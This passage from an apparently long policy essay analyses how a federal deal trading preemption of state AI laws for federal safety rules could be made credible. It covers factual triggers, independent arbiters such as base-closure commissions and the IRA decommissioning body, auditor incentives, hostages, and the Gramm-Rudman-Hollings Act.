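Congress has made laws depend on later events since the early republic. The Tariff Act of 1890 let sugar, coffee and some other goods enter the country duty-free, but required the president to suspend the exemption for any country whose duties on American products he found "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". Importers argued that Congress had given him the power to make law. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Field v. Clark* (1892), reasoning that Congress had decided what would happen and the president only determined whether the event it had named had occurred.

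*J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928) went further, upholding a law that let the president adjust tariffs to offset differences between domestic and foreign production costs. The Court required only that Congress give him an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it kept that test as recently as 2025. A few justices want a stricter test, but Justice Neil Gorsuch's 2019 dissent on their behalf accepted that Congress may make a rule depend on a factual finding by the executive. A trigger based on facts, such as whether an office is open and has spent its money, should therefore be safe under either test.

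Two other limits affect the drafting. In *Clinton v. City of New York*, the Court distinguished the 1890 tariff power from the power to cancel spending items partly because the earlier law required the president to act once he made his finding. So preemption should start or stop automatically when the conditions hold. And since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress may not give one chamber the power to decide. The safety side could not, for example, write a clause that let a Democratic Senate end preemption by itself.

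An inseverability clause, which says that a statute's parts stand or fall together, is legally less certain. When a court strikes down part of a statute, it usually keeps the rest. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), three justices wrote that courts should follow an express inseverability clause except in extraordinary circumstances. But such clauses are rare in federal law, and state courts have not always obeyed them. In 2006, Pennsylvania's highest court struck down a law's expense payments for legislators but let its raises for judges stand, even though the law had an inseverability clause.

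Such a clause can also discourage lawsuits. An AI company that challenged a disclosure rule as a violation of free speech would risk losing its preemption if it won. But someone who mostly wanted to save state laws might be glad to see the whole bargain fall. The clause would do nothing if a court threw out an agency's regulation and left the statute alone, as happened with methylene chloride. To cover that case, the trigger itself has to make preemption last only while the regulation is in force.

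### Sham rules

The 6p result assumes that the trigger detects real delivery. Suppose instead that it accepts any rule, however weak. Let x be the strength of the rule the agency issues, from 0 for an empty rule to 1 for the rule the safety side bargained for. The safety side then gets 10x − 4 and the preemption side gets 10 − 4x, the same payoffs as in the ordinary deal with x in place of p. At x = 0.2, the safety side loses 2 a year even though the agency met its deadline.

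The chemicals law has this weakness, because a finding that a chemical poses no unreasonable risk displaces state restrictions just as a strict rule would. A sympathetic EPA could therefore preempt the states without regulating the chemical. A 2026 House draft would also weaken the standard for the rules themselves. EPA now has to regulate a chemical until it no longer presents an unreasonable risk, but under the draft it would only have to minimize that risk "to the extent reasonably feasible", according to Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound Q1* (2026).

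One remedy is to write the minimum content into the statute, as Congress did in 1984. Another is the one-to-one matching that Bullock favors. If a rule of strength x removed only a share x of the state laws, both sides would get 6x, so the preemption side would want strong rules. TSCA does this in part by limiting preemption to the uses and hazards that EPA considered.

Matching by subject would have substantially changed the White House's March 2026 framework. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* finds that the framework would impose obligations on AI developers only in the area of child safety, but would also override state laws on frontier safety. Under a matching rule, those laws would survive until Congress replaced them.

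### People who would rather block delivery

Escrow gives each side as a whole a reason to want delivery, but some of its members may still lose from it. Suppose a state official on the safety side values the state's own AI laws at 8 a year and federal rules at 5. The official loses 3 a year when the trade goes through, and can prevent that loss by opposing the agency's budget or challenging its rules in court. In an ordinary deal, the official would gain nothing by blocking the federal rules, because the state laws would already be gone.

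The preemption side has the same problem. Companies brought the challenge that ended the methylene chloride rule, whatever the industry as a whole had wanted in 2016. A firm that sells one product may care far more about the rule on that product than about a uniform national system.

A hammer makes such blocking less useful, because stopping the agency only brings the default rule into force. The exception for litigation in the 2013 immigration bill had a similar effect. Neither helps much if the blockers cut the agency's funding, so whoever drafts the trigger has to decide whether preemption should wait until the agency is fully funded. If it does, opponents of preemption can delay it by withholding the money, and if it doesn't, opponents of the safety rules can underfund the agency and still get preemption.

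### Uncertainty for companies

A company wants to know which rules will apply when it releases a model, and escrow makes that harder to predict. State laws stay in force for an unknown time, then give way to federal rules, and might come back after a bad budget year. If this uncertainty cut the value of preemption from 10 to 7, the preemption side's expected gain would fall from 6p to 3p. Below a value of 4, that side would be better off without the deal.

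A grace period would reduce the problem. Suppose state laws returned six months after a breach, unless the government had repaired it by then. The safety side would lose at most 2 from each breach, half its yearly loss from preemption. An administration could abuse this by restoring funds just before the six months ended and withholding them again the next year, so the law should limit how often it can use the grace period.

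The chemicals law pauses new state restrictions only while EPA evaluates a chemical. For AI, Congress could also pause new state laws briefly while the agency writes its rules, which would give companies some relief immediately. The pause would have to end on a fixed date whether or not the rules were ready.

### A trigger for incident reporting

Incident reporting, the easiest first step in a gradual deal, would also suit a first trigger. In plain words, with amounts and dates as placeholders, the provision could read:

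1. A company that trains a frontier AI model must report any critical safety incident to the federal AI incident office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.
2. The Commerce Secretary may add to this duty by regulation but may not weaken it. State attorneys general may enforce it in federal court.
3. State laws that require reports of the same incidents stay in force until the office has operated for 90 days, has spent at least $2 million on this work, and has given a written assessment of every report it has received.
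4. Once all three conditions hold, no state may require a separate report of the same incidents. The office must send each state a copy of any report that concerns it. States may continue to regulate every other subject.
5. State reporting laws return if the office spends less than $10 million in any later fiscal year, leaves a report without an assessment for 60 days, or loses its authority to collect reports. They return after 120 days unless the office corrects the failure first. It may use this grace period once every three years.
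6. A state may pass a reporting law at any time, to take effect if paragraph 5 restores its authority.
7. If a court holds paragraph 1, 3 or 5 invalid, paragraph 4 has no effect.

The reporting duty is in the statute itself, so it does not depend on a regulation that might come late or require little. Until the office works properly, companies have to report to both the federal government and the states. They can end the duplication only by helping to get the office running.

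Paragraphs 3 and 5 refer to money spent rather than money appropriated, because an administration can withhold what Congress has appropriated, as it did in 2025. Paragraph 6 settles whether states could prepare laws in advance, which was unclear in the June draft.

The office could still satisfy these conditions with superficial assessments. Requiring each assessment to state a cause and recommend a response would make that harder, but someone would have to judge whether the recommendation was serious. If the Commerce Secretary made that judgment, the official with the most control over the office would also decide whether it had failed.

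## Independent arbiters: who decides whether a promise was kept

Congress could let an independent arbiter, rather than the Commerce Secretary, judge whether the incident office is doing its job. An arbiter is a body outside both factions that decides whether someone has kept a promise or met a condition. It is hard to find one that neither faction can dismiss, defund or fill with its allies.

### How strong an arbiter has to be

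In the running example, the preemption side saves 4 a year by withholding the safety rules. Let q be the chance that the arbiter detects this and F the penalty if it does. The expected penalty is qF, so the preemption side does at least as well by delivering the rules when qF is at least 4. If the arbiter catches half of all breaches, the penalty must be at least 8.

The preemption side might also abolish or take control of the arbiter. If the chance of that is r, delivering is in its interest when q(1 − r)F is at least 4. The table shows the smallest penalty F that meets this condition.

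| Chance of detection, q | Arbiter is safe (r = 0) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 16 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

An obvious penalty is to suspend preemption for a year, and the preemption side would then lose 10. With that penalty, q(1 − r) must be at least 0.4, so an arbiter that catches half of all breaches can have at most a 20 percent chance of being captured.

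Arbiters also make mistakes. Suppose this one finds a breach 10 percent of the time when the preemption side has delivered. Delivering now lowers the chance of a penalty only from 50 percent to 10 percent, so F has to be at least 10. With F at 10, a preemption side that always delivered would lose an average of 1 a year to wrongful penalties, cutting its gain from the deal from 6 to 5.

### Why politicians empower people they cannot control

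William Landes and Richard Posner argued in *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective* (1975) that legislators put up with judges they cannot fire because independent judges make laws worth more. A judge who depended on the current majority would read old statutes the way that majority liked, and groups that had bargained for those statutes would lose them whenever power changed hands. A judge with life tenure can enforce the original deal, which lets legislators offer longer-lasting laws, even if a ruling sometimes annoys them. But life tenure also frees the judge from the majority that made the deal, and gives the judge no particular reason to care about it.

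*Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, 1987) argues that a coalition in Congress cannot watch an agency forever, so it writes procedures that favor the groups it wants to help. The coalition can decide who gets notice of a new rule, who may submit evidence and who has to prove what. For example, federal drug law requires a company to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, while the 1976 chemicals law required EPA to show that a new chemical was dangerous before restricting it.

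The burden of proof also determines who suffers when an agency is short of staff. If an AI developer needed approval before releasing a model, an underfunded agency would hold up the release, and the developer would lobby to increase the agency's budget. If the agency had to prove a model dangerous to stop its release, an underfunded agency would let the model through.

Terry Moe was more pessimistic. In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), he argued that agencies often work badly because people who opposed them helped design them. Supporters need opponents' votes to pass the law, and opponents demand structures that weaken the agency in return. Supporters also cause problems. They expect to lose power one day, so they bind the agency with rigid rules that a hostile successor can't easily change. One of Moe's cases is the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which for years had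 to invite outside groups to draft its safety standards before it could write its own.

Moe's account gives the safety side a reason to read the administrative sections of a bill as closely as its list of duties. According to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a single line in the Act's definitions creates the office that would carry out most of its requirements. That could be hasty drafting rather than sabotage, but an unfriendly Secretary could easily neglect an office with so little written about it.

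Parties do not always want to protect their policies from successors, since protection usually makes a policy less effective or harder to adjust. Rui de Figueiredo modeled this choice in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (2002) and found that groups with poor electoral prospects are the ones that insulate policy when they get the chance. A group that expects to govern will often prefer to stay free to change policy.

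Suppose a policy is worth 10 a year to a faction while its allies hold power and nothing otherwise, and an insulated version would be worth 6 a year whoever governs. The faction should insulate the policy if it expects its allies to hold power less than 60 percent of the time. If both AI factions are losing influence, as Leicht thinks, both should be willing to give up some of a policy's value to have an arbiter.

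### Closing military bases

By the 1980s, most members of Congress agreed that the United States had too many military bases, but hardly any wanted to lose one of their own. A 1977 law required the Pentagon to notify Congress and study the environmental effects before a large closure. This gave members time to stop closures, and the Pentagon closed no major base for about a decade.

In 1988 Congress let the Secretary of Defense appoint a commission to choose which military bases to close. The Secretary had to accept or reject the whole list, and Congress could stop the closures only by passing a resolution against all of them. The commission proposed closing 86 bases, and in April 1989 the House voted 381 to 43 against a resolution to block the list.

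The following January, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney proposed a list of his own, and Democrats complained that it fell mostly on Democratic districts. Congress responded with a more independent process:

1. The president nominated eight commissioners for each round, after consulting the leaders of both parties in Congress, and the Senate confirmed them. If he missed the deadline for nominations, the round ended.
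2. The Secretary of Defense published a plan for the size of the armed forces and criteria for choosing bases, and then a list of closures.
3. Congress's auditors reviewed the list. The commission held public hearings and could change a recommendation only if the Secretary had "deviated substantially" from the plan and the criteria.
4. The president accepted or rejected the whole list. If he rejected it, the commission could revise it once.
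5. The closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against the whole list within 45 days. The president could veto the resolution.

Commissions followed this process in 1991, 1993 and 1995, and a nine-member commission used a similar one in 2005. Congress never blocked a list. Counting the 1988 round, the Pentagon closed more than 350 installations and estimates that it saves about $12 billion a year as a result.

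Members cast a single vote on the whole list and could not amend it, so no member could trade votes to remove one base. A member whose district lost a base could vote against the list and tell voters so, knowing that it would survive. Losers also had little recourse in court. When Senator Arlen Specter sued to save the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, the Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that judges could not review the president's decision to accept a list.

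The process still depended on trust. In 1995 the commission voted to close large Air Force maintenance depots in Sacramento and San Antonio. President Clinton accepted the list but promised to keep many of the jobs there by handing the work to private contractors. Republicans accused him of protecting voters in California and Texas before the 1996 election. The Pentagon asked for more rounds, and Congress refused until 2001.

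For the AI trade, the base-closure commissions are a better model for choosing the terms than for enforcing them. A commission could match state AI laws with the federal duties that would replace them, and Congress could vote on the whole package, so members couldn't strip out audits while keeping preemption. But each base commission finished its work in a few months and then disbanded, so nobody had much time to capture it. The Pentagon also wanted the closures and carried them out itself. An arbiter for AI safety rules would have to work for years, possibly against the wishes of the administration in charge of them.

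### Disarming the IRA

The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 created a government for Northern Ireland in which unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, would share power with nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Many unionists refused to govern alongside Sinn Féin, a party linked to the Irish Republican Army (IRA), as long as the IRA kept its weapons. The IRA would not disarm until it knew whether unionists would share power.

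The British and Irish governments set up an independent commission in 1997 to verify disarmament. They chose John de Chastelain, a retired Canadian general, to lead it, with colleagues from Finland and the United States. Neither the unionists nor the IRA could dismiss its members. The commission could not punish anyone, and the Agreement set a two-year target for disarmament but no penalty for missing it.

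| Date | What the commission reported | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2000 | The IRA had not said when it would start disarming | Britain suspended the shared government until May |
| October 2001 | The IRA had put some weapons beyond use | Unionist ministers returned to the government |
| October 2003 | The IRA had disposed of a larger quantity, but the details were secret | The unionist leader David Trimble halted a plan to restore the government, which Britain had suspended again in 2002 |
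| September 2005 | The IRA had put all its weapons beyond use | The parties restored the government in May 2007 |

The 2003 report shows that an arbiter can do its job and still fail to persuade anyone. De Chastelain had seen the weapons, but the IRA had made secrecy a condition, so he could not say how many there were or what had happened to them. Trimble could not persuade his supporters to accept the deal on a foreign general's word. The next year Ian Paisley, by then leader of the larger unionist party, demanded photographs, and the IRA refused. In 2005 a Catholic priest and a Methodist minister watched the disarmament and vouched for it publicly. Paisley was still not satisfied, but less than two years later he was leading a government with Sinn Féin.

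A second body, the Independent Monitoring Commission, had begun work in 2004 and reported on whether paramilitary groups were still recruiting, training and committing crimes. In 2006 it found that the IRA had abandoned terrorism, which probably reassured unionists more than another weapons count would have.

Disarmament took about seven years instead of two. The commission gave the IRA a way to disarm without surrendering to its enemies, but the pressure to do so came from elsewhere. The attacks of September 11, 2001 made American supporters much less tolerant of armed groups, and a huge bank robbery in 2004, which the police blamed on the IRA, embarrassed Sinn Féin. The threat of losing places in government added to the pressure.

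AI companies also have good reasons for secrecy, since a full report on a model's dangerous abilities could help criminals or competitors. An arbiter that could publish only "adequate" or "inadequate" might face the same trouble as de Chastelain. Congress could let each faction name an observer with a security clearance to watch the tests. This would cost little and might persuade people who distrusted the arbiter.

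### Outside guarantors in civil wars

Two governments oversaw Northern Ireland's bargain, but most countries coming out of a civil war have no one to do this. Barbara Walter found in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) that 55 percent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in negotiated settlements, compared with only 20 percent of civil wars. She attributed the difference to the period after signing, when rebels usually have to disarm and disband, after which nothing stops the government from breaking its promises. Negotiations usually failed unless an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, in which case they succeeded whatever the parties had been fighting about.

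In *Committing to Peace* (2002), Walter studied 72 civil wars. The parties negotiated formally in 37, signed a settlement in 23 and carried it out in 13. So 10 of the 23 signed settlements failed, which suggests that agreeing on terms was only part of the problem.

Outside powers may prefer to guarantee settlements that would have lasted anyway, so the effect of a guarantee is probably smaller than these comparisons suggest. Guarantors can also withdraw. The United Nations sent about 2,500 peacekeepers to Rwanda to support a peace agreement signed in 1993. Two weeks after the genocide began in April 1994, the Security Council voted to cut the force to 270. Rwanda is an example of a high r in the arbiter condition.

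Congress has to find an arbiter inside the American government or among private companies, because no foreign government guarantees its bargains. The Supreme Court has recently made finding one harder.

### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For 90 years Congress could create commissions whose members the president could fire only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without claiming such a reason, and she sued.

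Slaughter lost 6 to 3 on June 29, 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to fire anyone who exercises it. Executive power includes writing rules for private companies, judging cases inside an agency and suing in the government's name, which are the main things an AI safety agency would do.

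The decision concerned only the FTC, but dozens of other commissions have similar protections, and the Congressional Research Service thinks they are now "on precarious legal footing". It also describes the old arrangement as a bargain in which Congress gave agencies great power on the condition that they would be independent. The president now has that power without the condition, and Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that Congress would probably need a veto-proof majority to take it back. The condition turned out to be much easier to cancel than the grant of power, and the safety side fears a similar imbalance in the AI trade.

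The Court left some room for independence. Chief Justice John Roberts named the Federal Reserve and ordinary federal courts as offices without executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). On the same day, the Court ruled against Trump's attempt to fire a Federal Reserve governor, citing the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that decision as a narrow ruling on the governor's right to argue her case.

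Congress may also keep independent agencies to help with its own work, according to the opinion as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. One such agency is GAO, Congress's auditor, which could report every year on whether the government had funded and enforced the AI safety rules. But giving its report automatic legal force would be risky. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court struck down a law that let the head of GAO determine how much the president had to cut from the budget, because an official whom Congress could remove could not exercise executive power.

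Congress can still limit what a commission does without restricting the president's power to fire its members. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules, which stop a commission from acting when too few members are present, and supermajority rules, which can require the consent of a member from the minority party. It warns that either kind of rule could slow an agency or stop it from acting.

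Whether such rules help the safety side depends on what happens when the commission cannot act. Suppose preemption continues until a five-member commission votes that the government has broken its promise. The president can fire the members most likely to vote that way, and preemption stays. Now suppose preemption lasts only while at least four commissioners certify each year that the government has kept its promise. Firing members would then gain the president nothing, because the commission would lack the votes to certify and preemption would lapse. He could still nominate friendlier members, but a Senate controlled by the other party could refuse to confirm them.

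### Courts after *Loper Bright*

Federal judges are the hardest arbiters to remove, and since 2024 they have had more say over what statutes mean. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, fishermen challenged a rule that made them pay for the federal observers on their boats. The statute did not clearly allow or forbid the charge. Under *Chevron* deference, which dated from a 1984 case, courts had accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, and judges then check whether the agency stayed within its limits and explained its decision.

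This makes ambitious safety rules easier to challenge, so it lowers p unless the statute is explicit. The June draft's power to set a "minimum quality" for safety frameworks is an express grant of the kind that should survive a challenge. The decision also gives the safety side some protection, because an industry-friendly agency cannot widen preemption just by announcing a broad reading of "specifically regulating".

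But courts are much better at stopping an agency from doing too much than at making it do more. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the courts to make the Food and Drug Administration act against the drugs used in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. In 2004 the Court added that judges can order an agency to act only when a statute requires a specific step. A general duty to protect the public from dangerous AI would therefore be almost impossible to enforce in court, but a deadline might be enforceable, and the FRONTIER Act has several. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, lists three sets of rules due within 180 days, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the licensing of auditors.

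The same imbalance appears in the bill that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe and let the company challenge that decision in federal court. A court could then correct an official who blocked a safe model, but nobody would correct an official who ignored a dangerous one unless the bill also gave someone the right to sue in that case.

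### Six candidates for the AI trade

Both factions have complained about who would be in charge. On September 29, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department. The board would set enforceable technical standards, and developers would have to give it access to new models at least 45 days before release. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz blocked the bill, saying it gave the board and the department too much authority and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges".

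| Candidate | Who appoints it | Who pays it | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, under the June draft | The Commerce Secretary names the director | Congress, usually each year | The Commerce Secretary |
| Trahan's AI security office, under the FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary names the Under Secretary who runs it | Congress, usually each year | The Commerce Secretary |
| Senate Democrats' AI Safety Board | Probably agency heads, as in Warner's earlier bill | Congress, through the Commerce Department | Probably the president or the officials who chose the members |
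| Licensed private auditors | The audited company, from a list of licensed firms | The audited company | The company, by hiring another firm, or the government, by revoking a license |
| Federal courts | The president, with the Senate's consent | Congress, which cannot cut a sitting judge's pay | Congress, by impeachment |
| State attorneys general | Voters in most states | The state | The state's voters, or its legislature by impeachment |

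The president could control the first three through the Commerce Secretary, whom he can fire. CAISI's history shows how easily an administration can redirect such a body. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it in 2025, as Kelley reported. A bill the House Science Committee (2026) drafted in June would instead set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, still under the Commerce Secretary.

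A board is not much more independent than an office with one head if the same officials choose all its members. Warner had proposed an AI Risk Board in July. Under the bill text published by the U.S. Senate (2026), the Commerce Secretary, the director of the standards institute and the head of the government's cybersecurity agency, who all serve under the president, would each choose at least one member.

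The president does not control state attorneys general, but they have little power over the promise that matters most to the safety side. Under the FRONTIER Act, they could sue a company that broke the rules, at least until a federal lawsuit put theirs on hold. But they could not make Congress fund the AI security office or make the office write strict rules.

A court could be a better arbiter than CAISI, even though courts know less about AI, if it is less likely to be captured by the people it is supposed to judge. Suppose CAISI would detect 80 percent of the government's breaches but has a 60 percent chance of capture. The penalty would have to be at least 12.5 to deter a breach. If a court would detect only half of breaches but has a 5 percent chance of capture, a penalty of about 8.4 would be enough.

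Better information would help any arbiter. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act lets members of the public, which would include a company's own employees, report incidents confidentially. But the bill does not protect employees from being fired for reporting. Restoring the June draft's whistleblower protections would probably raise q more cheaply than hiring more inspectors.

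### Auditors and the companies that pay them

Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier AI models, according to ML Strategies. Its law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and to have "demonstrated competence", but nobody has yet settled what those terms mean for AI. Each AI company chooses and pays its auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He thinks only the risk of a lawsuit after an accident would discourage companies from hiring an auditor that approves them without scrutiny.

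The arbiter condition applies to auditors too. Suppose an auditor would lose a client worth $5 million in future fees by honestly reporting bad results, and the regulator has a 10 percent chance of catching a false report. The penalty for a false report would have to be at least $50 million to remove the financial incentive to lie. Few small auditing firms could pay that much, so they would have to face losing their license, and with it all their other clients.

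A better solution is to stop companies from choosing their auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Half the plants kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

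Under the usual system, many auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was well above it. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell exactly how much the random assignment contributed. Pollution is also easier to measure than a company's ability to control a frontier model.

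Another difficulty with AI auditing is that there are only a few frontier developers and not many people able to audit them, so the same firms would repeatedly audit the same developers even if the government made the assignments. An auditor might also hope that a developer will hire them later. Congress could at least pay auditors from a fee on all large developers, as it does with the board that has overseen corporate auditors since the Enron scandal.

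The June draft would have required CAISI's rules for auditors to cover conflicts of interest, funding disclosure and minimum audit requirements. Bullock thinks this could work if CAISI did it competently. It might, but the Commerce Secretary can dismiss CAISI's director at will, so an administration that wanted lenient audits could license lenient auditors.

### What happens after a bad audit

Even an honest auditor needs someone to act on the report. In a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked for audits to be "both mandatory and conducted independently". The June draft largely met both requests, but Bullock found that it did not clearly specify what would happen if an auditor judged a company's safeguards inadequate.

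CAISI could have penalized a developer that failed to hire an auditor or refused to hand over records on time. If the auditor found a potential hazard, the developer would have had to report it or face a $1 million civil penalty, according to the Washington Examiner. But a developer that met these requirements might still have been free to leave the hazard in place.

For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.02 percent of a year's sales. Delaying a new model by even a few days to fix a problem could cost the company far more. So although q might be high because the auditor had found the problem, F would still be close to zero.

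CAISI might have tried to close the gap by regulation, since the draft let it issue other rules "reasonably necessary to the administration" of the licensing system. But a company would have a good argument that a power to license auditors did not include a power to give orders to AI developers, and after *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide the question without deferring to CAISI. Bullock recommends putting the enforcement power in the statute, and Trahan's office signaled it was open to this.

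The law could give the developer 30 days to fix the problem or explain in writing why the auditor was wrong. If CAISI agreed with the auditor, it would have to order a correction by a fixed date, with daily penalties after that. If CAISI did nothing for 60 days, the auditor's recommendation would become binding until CAISI or a court decided otherwise. This default would give the auditor real power over the developer, which is a strong reason not to let the developer choose the auditor. Courts might object to private firms making binding rules, so CAISI would need the authority to overrule an auditor at any time.

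### Who checks the government

Auditors and safety agencies judge whether companies obey the rules. The safety side also needs someone to judge whether the government has funded and enforced those rules. Advocacy groups would struggle to bring that question to court, just as they struggled in the 2025 foreign aid case.

States could bring a funding shortfall to court in a different way. Suppose preemption applies only while the incident office spends at least $10 million a year, and one year it spends $3 million. If California then enforced its own reporting law against a developer, the developer would argue that federal law preempts it, and a judge would have to decide whether the condition for preemption still held. California would not be asking the judge to order any spending. The judge would need to look at one number in the office's accounts, which GAO could verify.

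This works only for conditions a judge can check without much expertise. It would not catch an office that spent all its money and then ignored what it learned. Judges in different states might also disagree, leaving companies unsure which law to follow, so Congress should send all such disputes to a single federal court.

A lawsuit can take years, and a faction that expects to lose influence cares little about a penalty that far away. If it weights each year at 0.475 of the one before, a penalty delayed two years deters it about a quarter as much as an immediate one. With q at one half, the penalty F would have to be about 35 instead of 8 to have the same effect. Congress could avoid most of that delay by letting state law apply once GAO confirms that the spending fell short, while the case is still pending.

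## Hostages and automatic penalties

An arbiter's finding that the government has broken its promise matters only if someone loses something as a result. A hostage is something of value that a party loses if it breaks a bargain. Rulers once handed over their children to guarantee treaties. Schelling suggested in *The Strategy of Conflict* that hostages may be the only way for enemies who distrust each other to make a deal where no court enforces agreements.

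Schelling gave the example of a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears the victim will go to the police. The victim can promise to stay silent, but once free he has no reason to keep the promise. Schelling's solution was for the victim to confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper can then let the victim go, because he can reveal the secret if the victim talks.

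In one round of the running example, a side gets 4 more by withholding than by delivering, whatever the other side does. Forfeiting 4 for withholding would make the two choices equal, and forfeiting more would make delivering better. Suppose each side posts a hostage worth 5, which it loses if it withholds. If the other side delivers, a side now gets 10 − 5 = 5 for withholding and 6 for delivering. If the other side withholds, a side gets −5 for withholding and −4 for delivering. Both sides therefore deliver and get their hostages back.

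Deterring a breach that lasts for years takes a larger hostage. If the preemption side underfunded the safety rules for ten years, it would save 40, so losing 5 once would not stop it. It would have to lose at least 4 every year.

### What makes a good hostage

The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A supplier can often make a product more cheaply with equipment built for one customer, but that equipment is worth little if the customer cancels. The supplier may therefore use general-purpose equipment and charge more. If the customer hands over something the supplier can keep after a cancellation, the supplier can safely buy the specialized equipment, and the customer gets a lower price.

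The customer then has to worry that the supplier will invent a reason to keep the hostage. A good hostage is therefore worth a lot to the giver but little to the holder. Williamson imagined a king who loves his two daughters equally and has to send one as a hostage. The king should send the less beautiful one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her.

The loss should also follow a breach automatically. A holder who has to choose whether to punish may decide that punishing is too much trouble, and one who can punish at will may use that power to demand more than the original deal promised.

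Finally, the parties should not be able to agree to cancel the penalty, which is the hardest condition for Congress to meet.

### When both sides want to cancel the penalty

A penalty falls due only after a party has broken the deal. If carrying it out would hurt both sides, both can gain by calling it off, which economists call renegotiation. A party that expects renegotiation has less to fear from breaking the deal.

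Suppose the preemption side would lose 6 under a penalty and the safety side would lose 2. Canceling the penalty would save them 8 together. If they split that equally, each side should gain 4. Cancellation alone gives the safety side only 2, so the preemption side makes a concession worth another 2. The preemption side therefore loses 2 instead of 6, which is less than the 4 it saved by withholding.

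More generally, suppose the penalty imposes a loss of F on the side that broke the deal and gives the other side a gain of G, which is negative if the penalty hurts that side too. An equal split then leaves the side that broke the deal with a loss of (F + G)/2.

| What the penalty does to the other side | Real cost of a penalty of 10 | Penalty needed to deter a breach worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Costs it as much as the side that broke the deal | 0 | No penalty is large enough |
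| Costs it half as much | 2.5 | 16 |
| Nothing | 5 | 8 |
| Gives it half of what the other loses | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| Gives it everything the other loses | 10 | 4 |

This conflicts with Williamson's advice. The safety side would not be tempted to seize a hostage that was worthless to it, but after a real breach it would also give the hostage back for little in return. An independent arbiter can ease the conflict, because if the safety side cannot declare a breach by itself, it can safely hold a hostage it would like to keep.

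### Gramm-Rudman-Hollings

Congress has twice tried to force itself into a budget deal by threatening cuts that most members did not want. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set deficit limits that fell from $171.9 billion in fiscal 1986 to zero in 1991. If the projected deficit was too far above the limit, automatic cuts would make up the difference. Half would come from defense and half from domestic programs, with exemptions for Social Security and some programs for poor people. Phil Gramm, one of the act's three Senate sponsors, later said that its purpose was to force a compromise by threatening cuts, and that making the cuts was never the goal.

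The first cuts, of $11.7 billion, took effect in March 1986. That July, in *Bowsher v. Synar*, the Supreme Court struck down the role of the head of GAO in triggering them. Congress gave the job to the White House budget office in 1987. The same law raised the next year's deficit limit from $108 billion to $144 billion and postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993.

The two parties also found ways to avoid the cuts without changing the law. The cuts depended on a forecast of the deficit, so an optimistic forecast could prevent them even if the actual deficit turned out much larger. Congress also moved a military payday into a different fiscal year to make the deficit look smaller. The original limit for 1990 was $36 billion, but the deficit was $221 billion.

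By that autumn, the law would have cut many programs by about a third while American troops were deploying to the Persian Gulf. President George H. W. Bush and Congress instead agreed on tax increases and spending limits worth almost $500 billion over five years, and replaced the fixed deficit targets. The threat of such large cuts probably helped produce this deal, but only after Congress had mostly avoided the penalty for five years.

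### The Budget Control Act

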